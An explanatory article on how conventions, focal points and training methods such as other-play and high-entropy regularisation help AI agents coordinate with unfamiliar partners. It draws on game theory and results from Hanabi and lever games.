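# Whether predictable conventions make AI agents better partners for unfamiliar humans and other AIs

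## Conventions, predictability and partners who have never met

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that works because people expect it of one another, though a different pattern could have served instead. Driving on the left is a convention, and so are the meanings of most words. People rely on conventions whenever they must coordinate with someone they cannot consult. AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, face the same problem when they are used among strangers. A driverless car shares the road with drivers it has never encountered, and a program that books appointments may have to deal with another company's program. A very capable agent can still fail, because its success depends on each party correctly guessing what the other will do.

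Researchers have tried training agents out of their private habits, teaching them the habits of their likely partners, and having them follow a rule that everyone can read beforehand. Whether any of these methods produces a better partner is an empirical question, and understanding it takes some background from philosophy, game theory and machine learning.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. Each must keep to their own left or their own right. If they pick the same side they pass safely, and otherwise they collide. Score a safe pass as 1 for each driver and a collision as 0:

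| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each driver tosses a coin, each of the four cells comes up with probability 1/4. Two of the four are safe, so each driver's expected payoff is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Further reasoning does not improve on this. If A believes that B will keep left with probability *p*, keeping left is worth *p* to A and keeping right is worth 1 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/2, and the table gives A no reason to think *p* is higher or lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria recommends randomising in a game with these payoffs.

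A shared rule works by changing *p*. Once A expects B to keep left nine times in ten, keeping left has an expected payoff of 0.9 and keeping right has one of 0.1, so A keeps left, which gives B more reason to keep left too. At *p* = 1, both drivers get the full payoff and neither could gain by switching alone. The same reasoning applies to keeping right. Britain and France have opposite rules and both work, but a driver who follows one country's rule in the other risks a collision.

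### Lewis on convention, Schelling on focal points

The philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) on problems of this kind. In his analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention when it is common knowledge in the population that:

1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
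4. everyone wants all to follow R, so long as at most one person fails to;
5. there is a rival regularity R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would want all to follow on the same condition.

The fourth clause requires more than self-interest in conforming. A driver on a left-hand road keeps left for her own safety, but she also wants the one remaining driver who doesn't keep left to do so. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, since R′ would also have worked. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Without it, two strangers who both intend to keep left may doubt each other and swerve at the last moment.

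Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, a criticism that is important for machines. Pointing at a door to mean "go through it" is partly conventional, but a foreigner will probably understand it. A double tap on the nose could carry the same message, but a foreigner couldn't guess that signal because a triple tap would work just as well. In what follows, an *arbitrary convention* is one like the nose tap, where nothing in the task or in shared background favours it over its equivalents.

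Lewis took much of his approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Schelling told his subjects to meet a friend in New York on a given day, with no time or place arranged and no way to get in touch. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out to both parties is called a *focal point*.

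Focal points depend a lot on shared history. Schelling told Steelman in 2005, in *Thomas Schelling*, that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students, that New England students then met their dates in New York, and that all their trains ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central. The puzzle had first occurred to him on a road trip, after he and a friend lost each other in San Antonio. The three travellers spent an afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again, and all chose the main post office. The town hall also met their criteria, but they had arranged to collect letters from home at post offices along the route.

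Margaret Gilbert objected that people have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, unless they can also count on the other person to choose it. Two Yale students in 1955 could safely assume this of each other, but nobody can safely assume it of a program that has learned everything from playing a game against itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) argue in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points in general depend on labels that mean something to both sides because of a common past.

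### Scoring an agent with partners old and new

Machine-learning researchers put the strangers' problem into numbers. A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule of behaviour: for every history of what the agent has observed and done so far, it gives the probability of each possible next action. In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward, a pair of policies earns a single score, the expected joint return:

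J(π₁, π₂) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance events in the game and in the policies. The two drivers' game has only one step, so J is either 1 or 0 when each policy is a fixed choice of side.

In *self-play*, an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself or with its own training partner, and the training procedure searches for the pair (π₁, π₂) that maximizes J. *Cross-play* pairs agents that were trained independently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compare the two. Researchers train several pairs, enter the score of every combination in a square matrix, and compare the average on the diagonal (partners who trained together) with the average off it (partners who did not).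 A large gap indicates that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that learn to avoid collisions by self-play, with each training run settling at random on swerving left or swerving right. Partners from the same run never crash, while partners from different runs crash half the time. On the payoffs above, they score 1 in self-play and 1/2 in cross-play, so with strangers the trained robots do no better than the coin toss. The matrix also shows which conventions are in use, because left-swervers score 1 with each other and 0 with right-swervers, which splits it into two blocks. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses cross-play scores in this way to identify conventions, and allows for adaptive policies that belong to more than one block because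 they can work with either kind of partner.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of cooperating with a new partner at the first meeting, when the designers may have agreed on a general training method but not on the behaviour it produces. Hu and colleagues framed it as advising independent designers on which learning procedure they should all adopt if their agents will later meet without warning. Researchers disagree about how much the designers may share. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a common procedure can itself settle arbitrary choices implicitly, and proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds.

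*Ad hoc teamwork* requires no such agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces its formal statement to Peter Stone and colleagues and lists its assumptions: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot control their behaviour, and all of them share a common objective, though some may also have goals of their own. The survey's example is a drop-in football match among strangers. Teammates may be of any origin, including agents trained by self-play. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) puts language models in this position, with no shared training and no agreed protocol.

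Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent has the same reward. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two, because a zero-shot agent only has to work with partners whose designers also prepared them for strangers. Nobody has trained human partners to work with these agents, so a high cross-play score among similar agents is weak evidence about how well people will work with any of them.

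### Hanabi, where a hint can mean more than its words

Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

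On each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that colour or rank in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of eight information tokens.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token.
- *Play a card.* If the card comes next in its stack it stays there. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the game ends when the stacks are complete, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play and must learn the colour and rank of each, so players who take hints only at face value will not have enough hints.

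At the start of a two-player game, you hold five cards you cannot see, and your partner, who holds no red cards, tells you that only your newest card is red. Taken literally, the hint means that the card is one of the ten red cards in the deck. Three of those are 1s, and only a 1 can be played on an empty table, so playing the card would fail with probability 7/10. If you and your partner share a convention that a colour hint on a single card means "play this", the card must be a red 1, and you can play it safely. You have then learned the card's colour, its rank and what to do with it from a hint that used one token. But if your partner follows a different convention and meant "keep this, it is the 5", playing the card loses the team a life and the only red 5 in the deck.

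Bard and colleagues note that beginners make inferences of this sort in their first game, because a partner would have little reason to mention a useless card. Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, in which a player hints at a teammate's card that is not yet playable. The player whose turn comes in between is supposed to realise that they must be holding the missing card, and to play it unseen. If that player is a stranger who does not know the move, the finesse fails.

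Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how far human play goes beyond the literal content of hints. For 9,017 plays from 425 games on a public website, they computed the probability of failure given only what the hints literally established and the cards in view. Players failed about 26 percentage points less often than this predicted, and about 41 points less often when a colour hint had just touched the card. A partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would also produce such a gap, so it doesn't prove that players used a convention. The players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may well show a smaller effect.

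Learning programs develop their own conventions, which can fail with unfamiliar partners. In 2019, Bard and colleagues tested two learning methods whose best agents averaged 20.6 and 22.7 points in two-player self-play. When they paired agents from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero.

### Predictable to whom

People have long wanted machine teammates to be predictable. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) recounts that Gary Klein and colleagues included predictability among ten challenges for automation in 2004. But an agent can be perfectly regular and still be unpredictable to the partner it is working with.

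Bard and colleagues tested HatBot, a hand-written program for five-player Hanabi. HatBot works out a recommended action for each of its four teammates, assigns each action a number, adds the numbers, divides by a fixed number, and chooses a hint that encodes the remainder. Each teammate can see every hand except their own, so they can work out the other three recommendations, subtract them, and recover their own. HatBot always gives the same hint in the same situation, and another HatBot reads it without error. Teams of HatBots averaged 22.56 points. But a newcomer who learns that her second card is blue will start thinking about blue cards, when the colour is only used to encode the recommendations.

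*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues, within Lewis's tradition, that a single individual can have conventions. An agent trained only through self-play looks like an example, because its habits solve a real coordination problem and it is the only party to them.

Robotics researchers distinguish *predictable* behaviour from *legible* behaviour. According to Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, a collaborator's behaviour is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal, and legible if people can easily infer the goal from it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together. Someone who knows which cup it is heading for will expect a straight reach. Someone who does not know will find out sooner if the arm swings wide to the left at the start, though that path is less natural. Experiments by Dragan,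 Lee and Srinivasa (2013), reported in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call behaviour explicable when it conforms to an observer's expectations. This is a separate property from predictability. If several equally short routes lead to a door, a robot surprises nobody by taking any of them, but nobody can say in advance which it will take. Behaviour can also be predictable without being explicable. A robot may take a long detour because its arm would otherwise hit a wall. Once only one route remains open to it, an observer can predict every further step and still find the whole trip odd.

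### Three ways to train for predictability

"Training an agent for predictability" can mean quite different things, and the narrow road example shows how they differ. Suppose the drivers can also pass on the verge at walking pace, which is safe whatever the other driver does but slow enough to be worth only 0.7.

An agent that *avoids arbitrary conventions* will crawl. With a complete stranger, this scores better than the 0.5 expected from choosing a side by coin toss, and it remains the best choice as long as the agent is less than 70 per cent sure which side the other driver will take. When a shared rule is available, however, crawling gives up 0.3. Other-play trains agents to avoid arbitrary conventions by randomly relabelling equivalent options, so that private habits no longer improve the score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists such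 methods alongside another large family, in which agents train with a varied population of partners and learn to adapt to each new one.

An agent that *copies its partners' existing conventions* sees that local drivers keep left and does the same. It earns the full payoff with the people it has learned from. But it needs records of their behaviour, and it will drive into the path of someone who learned to keep right.

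The remaining option is to *follow a publicly announced rule*, such as a highway code. The designers can pick a good rule because it need not match anyone's present habits, but the partner then has to learn it. Publishing the rule may not be enough. On Lewis's account, the partner must also expect the agent to follow it, and believe that the agent expects them to follow it too.

Each of these policies can be judged by whether it helps with a new partner and whether it makes the agent rigid or exploitable. An agent is rigid if it keeps to a convention when the partner or the situation makes another response better. SmartBot, another hand-written Hanabi program, works out what its teammates must know by assuming that they are all running SmartBot. With other partners, its deductions can become contradictory and rule out every possible value for a card in its own hand.

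Exploitation needs a conflict of interest. In Hanabi nobody can gain at a partner's expense, because the team has one score. In mixed-motive games, players' interests agree only in part. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, want an agent in such games to cooperate with like-minded partners and still protect itself from those who would take advantage. Predictability can make an agent easier to exploit. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, remark that a person who can anticipate a robot can plan around it "or even exploit it". In game theory's hawk-dove game, for example, two players who peacefully share an item worth 2 get 1 each, but a player who knows the other will give way can take the whole item.

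## Other-play, a method for training agents out of arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, proposed other-play in 2020 as a small change to self-play. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the method shuffles the game's interchangeable parts, such as colors, for the copy. A convention like "always choose the red one" therefore no longer leads both partners to choose the same object.

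### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explained the idea with a small game. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, the team receives that lever's reward; otherwise it receives nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no names or numbers that both players could use, and the players have agreed on nothing beforehand.

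Suppose you and your partner each choose a lever that pays 1. Neither of you has a reason to prefer any of the nine, so you each pick one at random. You match with probability 1/9, which makes the expected payoff about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so you can both identify it from the description of the game alone. If you both choose it, you get 0.9 for certain, about eight times as much.

The team does best when both players always pull the 0.9 lever, and mixing the two plans doesn't help. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks among the nine at random, the expected payoff is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. This is 0.11 at *q* = 0, falls to just below 0.10 near *q* = 0.11, and then rises to 0.9 at *q* = 1.

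Self-play doesn't find this solution, because a pair that trains together can settle on one of the nine better levers and earn a reward of 1. In 30 training runs of each method, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner's designer has also prepared for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to work with many self-play agents would learn to pick at random among the other nine levers. Each of those partners has settled on one of the nine, so none of them pulls the 0.9 lever.

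### Relabelling the partner

A *symmetry* of a task is a way of renaming its states, actions and observations that leaves the task itself unchanged. Write φ for the renaming. It must match each set one-to-one with itself, and for all states *s* and *s*′, actions *a* and observations *o* it must satisfy:

- P(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), so that actions have the same consequences;
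- R(φ(*s*), φ(*a*), φ(*s*′)) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so that they earn the same rewards;
- O(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = O(*o* | *s*, *a*), so that players see corresponding things equally often.

If a robot's goal is in the exact centre of a square room, flipping the map from left to right and swapping the commands "left" and "right" leaves the robot with the same problem. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because that changes the rewards. Φ stands for the set of all symmetries, including the one that renames nothing.

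A symmetry φ can also act on a policy π, producing a relabelled policy φ(π) that treats the renamed things exactly as π treats the originals. If π pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) pulls lever 7.

Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), other-play looks for the pair with the highest expected score when a random symmetry relabels the partner:

maximise J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

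If two agents always pull lever 3, J is 1, but J_OP is only 1/9, because a relabelled partner pulls lever 3 one time in nine. If both agents always pull the 0.9 lever, J and J_OP are both 0.9, because no symmetry swaps that lever with another.

Hu and colleagues proved that J_OP has a natural meaning. It equals the expected score of two players who each draw a symmetry independently and then follow their own relabelled policy, which describes two strangers whose private habits could be any version of the same general plan. The proof needs two facts. If the same symmetry relabels both players, their score does not change: two players who both pull lever 3 still meet if both move to lever 7. And if you combine one fixed symmetry with every member of Φ in turn, you get every member of Φ back exactly once, much as cutting a well-shuffled pack leaves it well shuffled. The argument then runs as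 follows:

1. By definition, J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ₂(π₂))], where φ₂ is random.
2. Draw a further random symmetry φ₁ and apply it to both players. By the first fact the score stays the same, so J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂)))].
3. Whatever φ₁ turned out to be, φ₁ followed through with a random φ₂ is itself a uniformly random symmetry, by the second fact. An independent random symmetry can therefore take its place: J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))].

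In the last expression, each player independently draws a relabelled policy uniformly at random. Hu and colleagues concluded that other-play is the best procedure for designers who share no labels. Without shared labels, they argued, no learning procedure can favour one version of a policy over another, so the best the designers can do is choose the policy that scores highest when every version is equally likely. If one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better by using a different procedure.

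The training program approximates the average over Φ by sampling. At the start of each practice game, it draws a symmetry for each agent separately and applies it to everything the agent sees and does. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours. Cards that one agent sees as red may look blue to its partner, and a hint of "red" then reaches the partner as "blue". The agents therefore cannot settle on a convention such as "red means discard", because the partner's name for that colour changes from game to game. The rest of the training procedure is unchanged, so programmers can add other-play to any self-play method if they can list the task's symmetries.

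### Twelve agents per method in Hanabi

For their main experiment, Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They trained it with and without other-play, and trained each version with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own hidden cards is playable, safe to discard or still unknown. For each of these four methods, they trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. Every pairing of agents within a method played 10,000 games.

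| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods scored about 24 out of 25 in self-play, so self-play scores alone would not have shown a difference between them. Other-play raised the base method's cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered its self-play score. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score even more, although it does not involve symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it pushes agents to rely on what they know about their cards, which limits their use of private codes.

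The agents' replies to hints show that partners in the failed pairings gave the same hint different meanings. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play its second. The best agent trained with other-play mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to prepare for a rank hint that would identify the card. Experienced human players can follow these hints, though they don't usually play this way.

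Other-play did not remove every arbitrary convention. The worst partner among the SAD agents trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't change this rule, so training with permuted colours gives an agent no reason to drop it. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another, while those with more complicated networks differed from one another in more ways.

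Hu and colleagues also reported two methods that failed. In the first, they trained agents in levels, with each level learning to play with the one below it and the lowest level acting at random. Over ten levels, cross-play never rose above 6.87 points. In the second, they trained two separate populations of four agents, which scored about 20 points when they played together. The two populations had given the colours different meanings, but this did little harm to their score because they seldom gave colour hints. Hu and colleagues judged these agents hard for people to play with, despite their respectable cross-play score.

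### Twenty players from a board-game club

To test whether other-play also helps with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best agent trained using both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent. The order varied, and nobody told the players anything about either agent. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent.

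People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On the same deck, the other-play agent's team scored higher 15 times, scored lower 3 times and tied twice. If the two agents were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand.

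The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure for these two agents and this group of players, but its size is much less certain. Twenty games per agent is a small sample, the players all came from one club, and each person met each agent only once. Hu and colleagues also let teams that lost their third life keep their points instead of scoring zero, which they thought more suitable for first meetings. If those teams had scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 13.75 for other-play or 3.75 for self-play, even if every surviving team had made a perfect 25. The other-play agent would probably still have come out ahead, but both averages would have been a good deal lower. An earlier hand-written agent, designed to play well with people, had averaged around 15 points with them, so other-play roughly matched careful hand-design.

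The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, whereas the self-play agents discussed earlier scored barely 2.5 with strangers. People still lost most of their games with this agent. Cross-play among such similar agents can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people. The experiment recorded scores but not which agent people preferred to play with.

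### Two good solutions that do not fit together

In 2021, Treutlein and colleagues identified an unstated assumption in the optimality proof, that only one policy maximises J_OP, apart from relabelled versions of it. Some games have several that aren't relabelled versions of each other, and these policies are incompatible with each other.

To show this, they first formalized the setting as a *label-free coordination game*. Each designer receives a copy of the task with its labels randomly scrambled, trains a pair of agents on that copy, and keeps one of them. The kept agents are then translated back into the original labels and play the original task together. A designer can recommend a learning procedure to the others, but cannot say "use the red lever", because nobody else knows which lever that is.

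Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the team gets 1 if both players pull the same lever and −1 otherwise. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first. The players have no basis for choosing a lever in round one, so both pick at random and match half the time.

If they fail to match in round one, nothing determines which of them should switch levers, so both must repeat their own choice with the same probability *p*. They match in round two only if exactly one of them repeats, which gives an expected payoff of 2*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = −(1 − 2*p*)². This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where the expected payoff is 0.

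If they did match, they can match again for certain, but there are two ways to do it. Both players can repeat the lever they pulled, or both can switch to the other one. Either plan has an expected total of:

½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½

This is the highest value that J_OP can take in the game. When a player who repeats meets one who switches, however, a match in round one guarantees a miss in round two, and the total is:

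½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats** | ½ | −½ |
| **Switches** | −½ | ½ |

This is the same problem as the narrow road, except that the players must match plans instead of sides of the road. Relabelling doesn't help, because each symmetry applies to the whole game. If you swap the names of the levers throughout, a player who repeats their choice still repeats it. When Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs with other-play, the pairs divided almost evenly between the two plans, 50.94% to 49.06%. Agents from different runs scored an average of −0.03 when paired.

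Treutlein and colleagues proposed other-play with tie-breaking as a remedy. Every designer trains several pairs, scores them with a ranking function that all designers share, and keeps the pair with the highest score. Their ranking function was a neural network with fixed random weights, which turned records of play into numbers in an arbitrary but repeatable way. When designers chose from eight or more pairs, cross-play rose to the optimum of 0.50. They proved that this procedure is optimal for label-free coordination.

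They did not regard the problem as solved. Of the 20 random ranking functions they tried, only four favoured repeating a lever that had just worked, and the other 16 led both agents to abandon it. Each function coordinates the agents as long as every designer uses the same one, so the choice of function is itself an arbitrary convention of the kind other-play was supposed to make unnecessary. A central authority could publish one function for everyone. Designers might also share a natural bias towards simple plans, which would favour repeating.

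Tie-breaking cannot help when every available solution is bad. In a second game, Treutlein and colleagues added a third lever and a third round, in which only one of the players has a job to do. The job doesn't affect whether the players match earlier, but it makes them distinguishable, and other-play uses this difference to designate one player to change levers after a miss in round one while the other stays put. The choice of player is arbitrary, and agents from different runs disagreed about it, as well as about whether to repeat or switch after a match. They averaged 0.90 in cross-play, out of a possible 2. Strangers who repeated after a match and tossed coins after a miss would expect 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5. Other-play never learns this more cautious plan, because its objective gives a higher score to the plan with a designated player.

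The same flaw may affect Hanabi. Other-play without the auxiliary task scored 23.93 in self-play and 15.32 in cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that incompatible solutions could account for this gap, which might otherwise look like a result of imperfect training. The agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits that explanation, since another agent could use every colour hint to mean "play your fourth card".

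Treutlein and colleagues wanted to stop designers from sharing details such as random tie-breaking functions. Under their stricter rule, designers share only high-level ideas, so small differences in programming might lead other-play to different solutions. Wolski and colleagues tested this in 2026 in Yokai, a cooperative game that its makers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They wrote 22 versions of the training code, which differed in such things as network type, learning-rate schedule and initial weights, and kept the 11 that averaged at least 5 points in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners trained with the same version and 4.85 with partners trained with another, so the differences in code did no measurable harm. The result covers one game and one underlying learning method, and a single team wrote all the versions. Independent teams might also disagree about larger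 matters, such as which symmetries the task has.

### Partners who see different tasks

Other-play also assumes that the partners know exactly what task they face and that this is common knowledge between them. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) object that this is rarely true outside games. For example, robots from different manufacturers may arrive at an earthquake site with different sensors, so each will have a slightly different picture of what needs doing.

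A small error in estimating payoffs can lead two partners to choose differently. Suppose one lever is worth 6 points and another 5.8, with a penalty of 2 for failing to match. One agent estimates the values as 6.1 and 5.7, while the other estimates them as 5.9 and 6.2. Each pulls the lever that looks better to it, and the team loses 2 points, even though matching on either lever would have earned at least 5.8.

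In the noisy version of zero-shot coordination, each agent receives its own distorted description of the task. The agents share only knowledge of the range of possible tasks and the statistics of the distortion. Anwar and colleagues showed that existing methods can handle this if the problem is recast as a larger game. The true task becomes a hidden part of that game's state, and each agent's distorted description becomes a private observation. Everyone knows the rules of the larger game, so designers can apply other-play to it as before.

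They tested the approach on three levers with random payoffs, in a 16-round game in which agents saw each other's previous choices. Agents trained by other-play with a fixed level of noise in their view of the payoffs coordinated well with partners at the same level. When one agent saw the payoffs much more clearly than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had seen them poorly. Agents trained across many noise levels did better. If one saw the true payoffs and the other saw a very noisy version, the pair scored about as well as two fully informed agents, because the poorly informed agent had learned to follow its partner's choices.

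Pairs in which only one partner had received the broader training lost most of this advantage, doing little better than two agents with the narrower training. Noisy other-play, like the original, therefore depends on how the other designer trained the partner. Designers must also agree on a model of the noise, although the agents in the lever game tolerated moderate errors about each other's noise levels.

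### Compatible agents without a list of symmetries

Listing the symmetries is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are clearly interchangeable, but it may be impossible in tasks with less obvious structure. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them. The method looks for transformations of a policy that preserve its expected score, including equivalences that simple renaming can't capture. It learned eleven such transformations in Hanabi, and five agents trained by other-play averaged 23.59 points with partners transformed by them. But the learned symmetries are approximate, and the method may miss some.

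Another line of work does not use symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) obtained compatible agents by raising a setting that standard training methods already have. The *entropy* of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices across actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Training methods commonly give agents a small bonus for entropy so that they keep exploring, and a coefficient α sets its size. Forkel and colleagues made α much larger than usual, then removed the randomness after training by having each agent always take its most probable action.

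Their example is a game with three actions, in which both players receive the amount shown:

| | B takes 1 | B takes 2 | B takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A takes 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **A takes 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A takes 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2. When agents from different pairs play together, they earn 2 half the time and lose 2 otherwise, averaging 0. Action 3 earns 1 whatever the partner does. A large entropy bonus stops the agents from committing to action 1 or 2 early on. While the partner is equally likely to take either, the gains and losses from action 1 cancel, leaving only what it earns when the partner takes action 3. Action 3 therefore earns more on average, and the agents come to favour it. In this game, the change occurs at a value of α between 1.0 and 1.2.

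Forkel and colleagues proved that every task of this general type has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the symmetries of the task, including ones nobody has listed. The theorem covers an idealised case in which the policy is a complete table of probabilities and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to the noisy, finite steps of real training, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present the extension as a conjecture.

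The effect in Hanabi was nonetheless large. With a standard learning method and no knowledge of the colour symmetry, the average scores were:

| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

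The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from a method designed specifically for zero-shot coordination. It is also well above the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reported in 2020, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier figure averages over four network designs and uses an older base method. These results come from four or five training runs per setting, in which agents were paired with others trained the same way. Earlier zero-shot methods had also improved scores with human proxies, which are models that imitate recorded human play, but cross-play among similar agents is still weak evidence of how well they would play with people.

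High entropy can also ruin a solution that depends on the partner acting reliably. In a game that Forkel and colleagues took from earlier work, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob wins 10 points for guessing which and loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. A private code such as "on means cat" earns 10 with a training partner and −10 with a stranger who uses the opposite code. Showing the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 with anyone, and high-entropy training finds this solution. If Alice must give up 8 points to show the animal, doing so still earns 2, which is better than ending the game. But high-entropy training makes Bob vary his choices, so he guesses wrong too often for showing the animal to be worthwhile, and Alice learns to end the game instead. Similarly, in Yokai, agents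 from different runs became compatible only at entropy levels so high that they could no longer learn to play well.

### When nothing stands out

Other-play and high-entropy training both discourage arbitrary choices, so agents trained with them have no way to coordinate when a task offers only arbitrary choices. If all ten levers in the lever game gave a reward of 1, nothing would distinguish one lever from another, and two strangers could expect an average reward of only 1/10.

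*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a card game built around this difficulty. Two agents have seven steps in which they can look over five cards, and then they must privately pick the same one. Ordinary self-play agents scored perfectly with their own partners but at chance, one in five, with unfamiliar ones. Other-play agents scored at chance with both. High-entropy training did not raise scores with unfamiliar partners above chance at any setting.

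People in this position might watch each other's eyes and settle on a card that both are looking at. Benintendi and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability. Each agent receives a map of where its partner was attending a moment earlier, and earns an extra reward in training for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. Combined with other-play, this raised the score to 0.872 with training partners and 0.823 with strangers. Without other-play, the agents went back to private conventions and scored at chance with strangers, even though they could still see each other's attention. Other-play alone also failed, so the agents needed both a way to avoid private conventions and a shared signal for building temporary ones.

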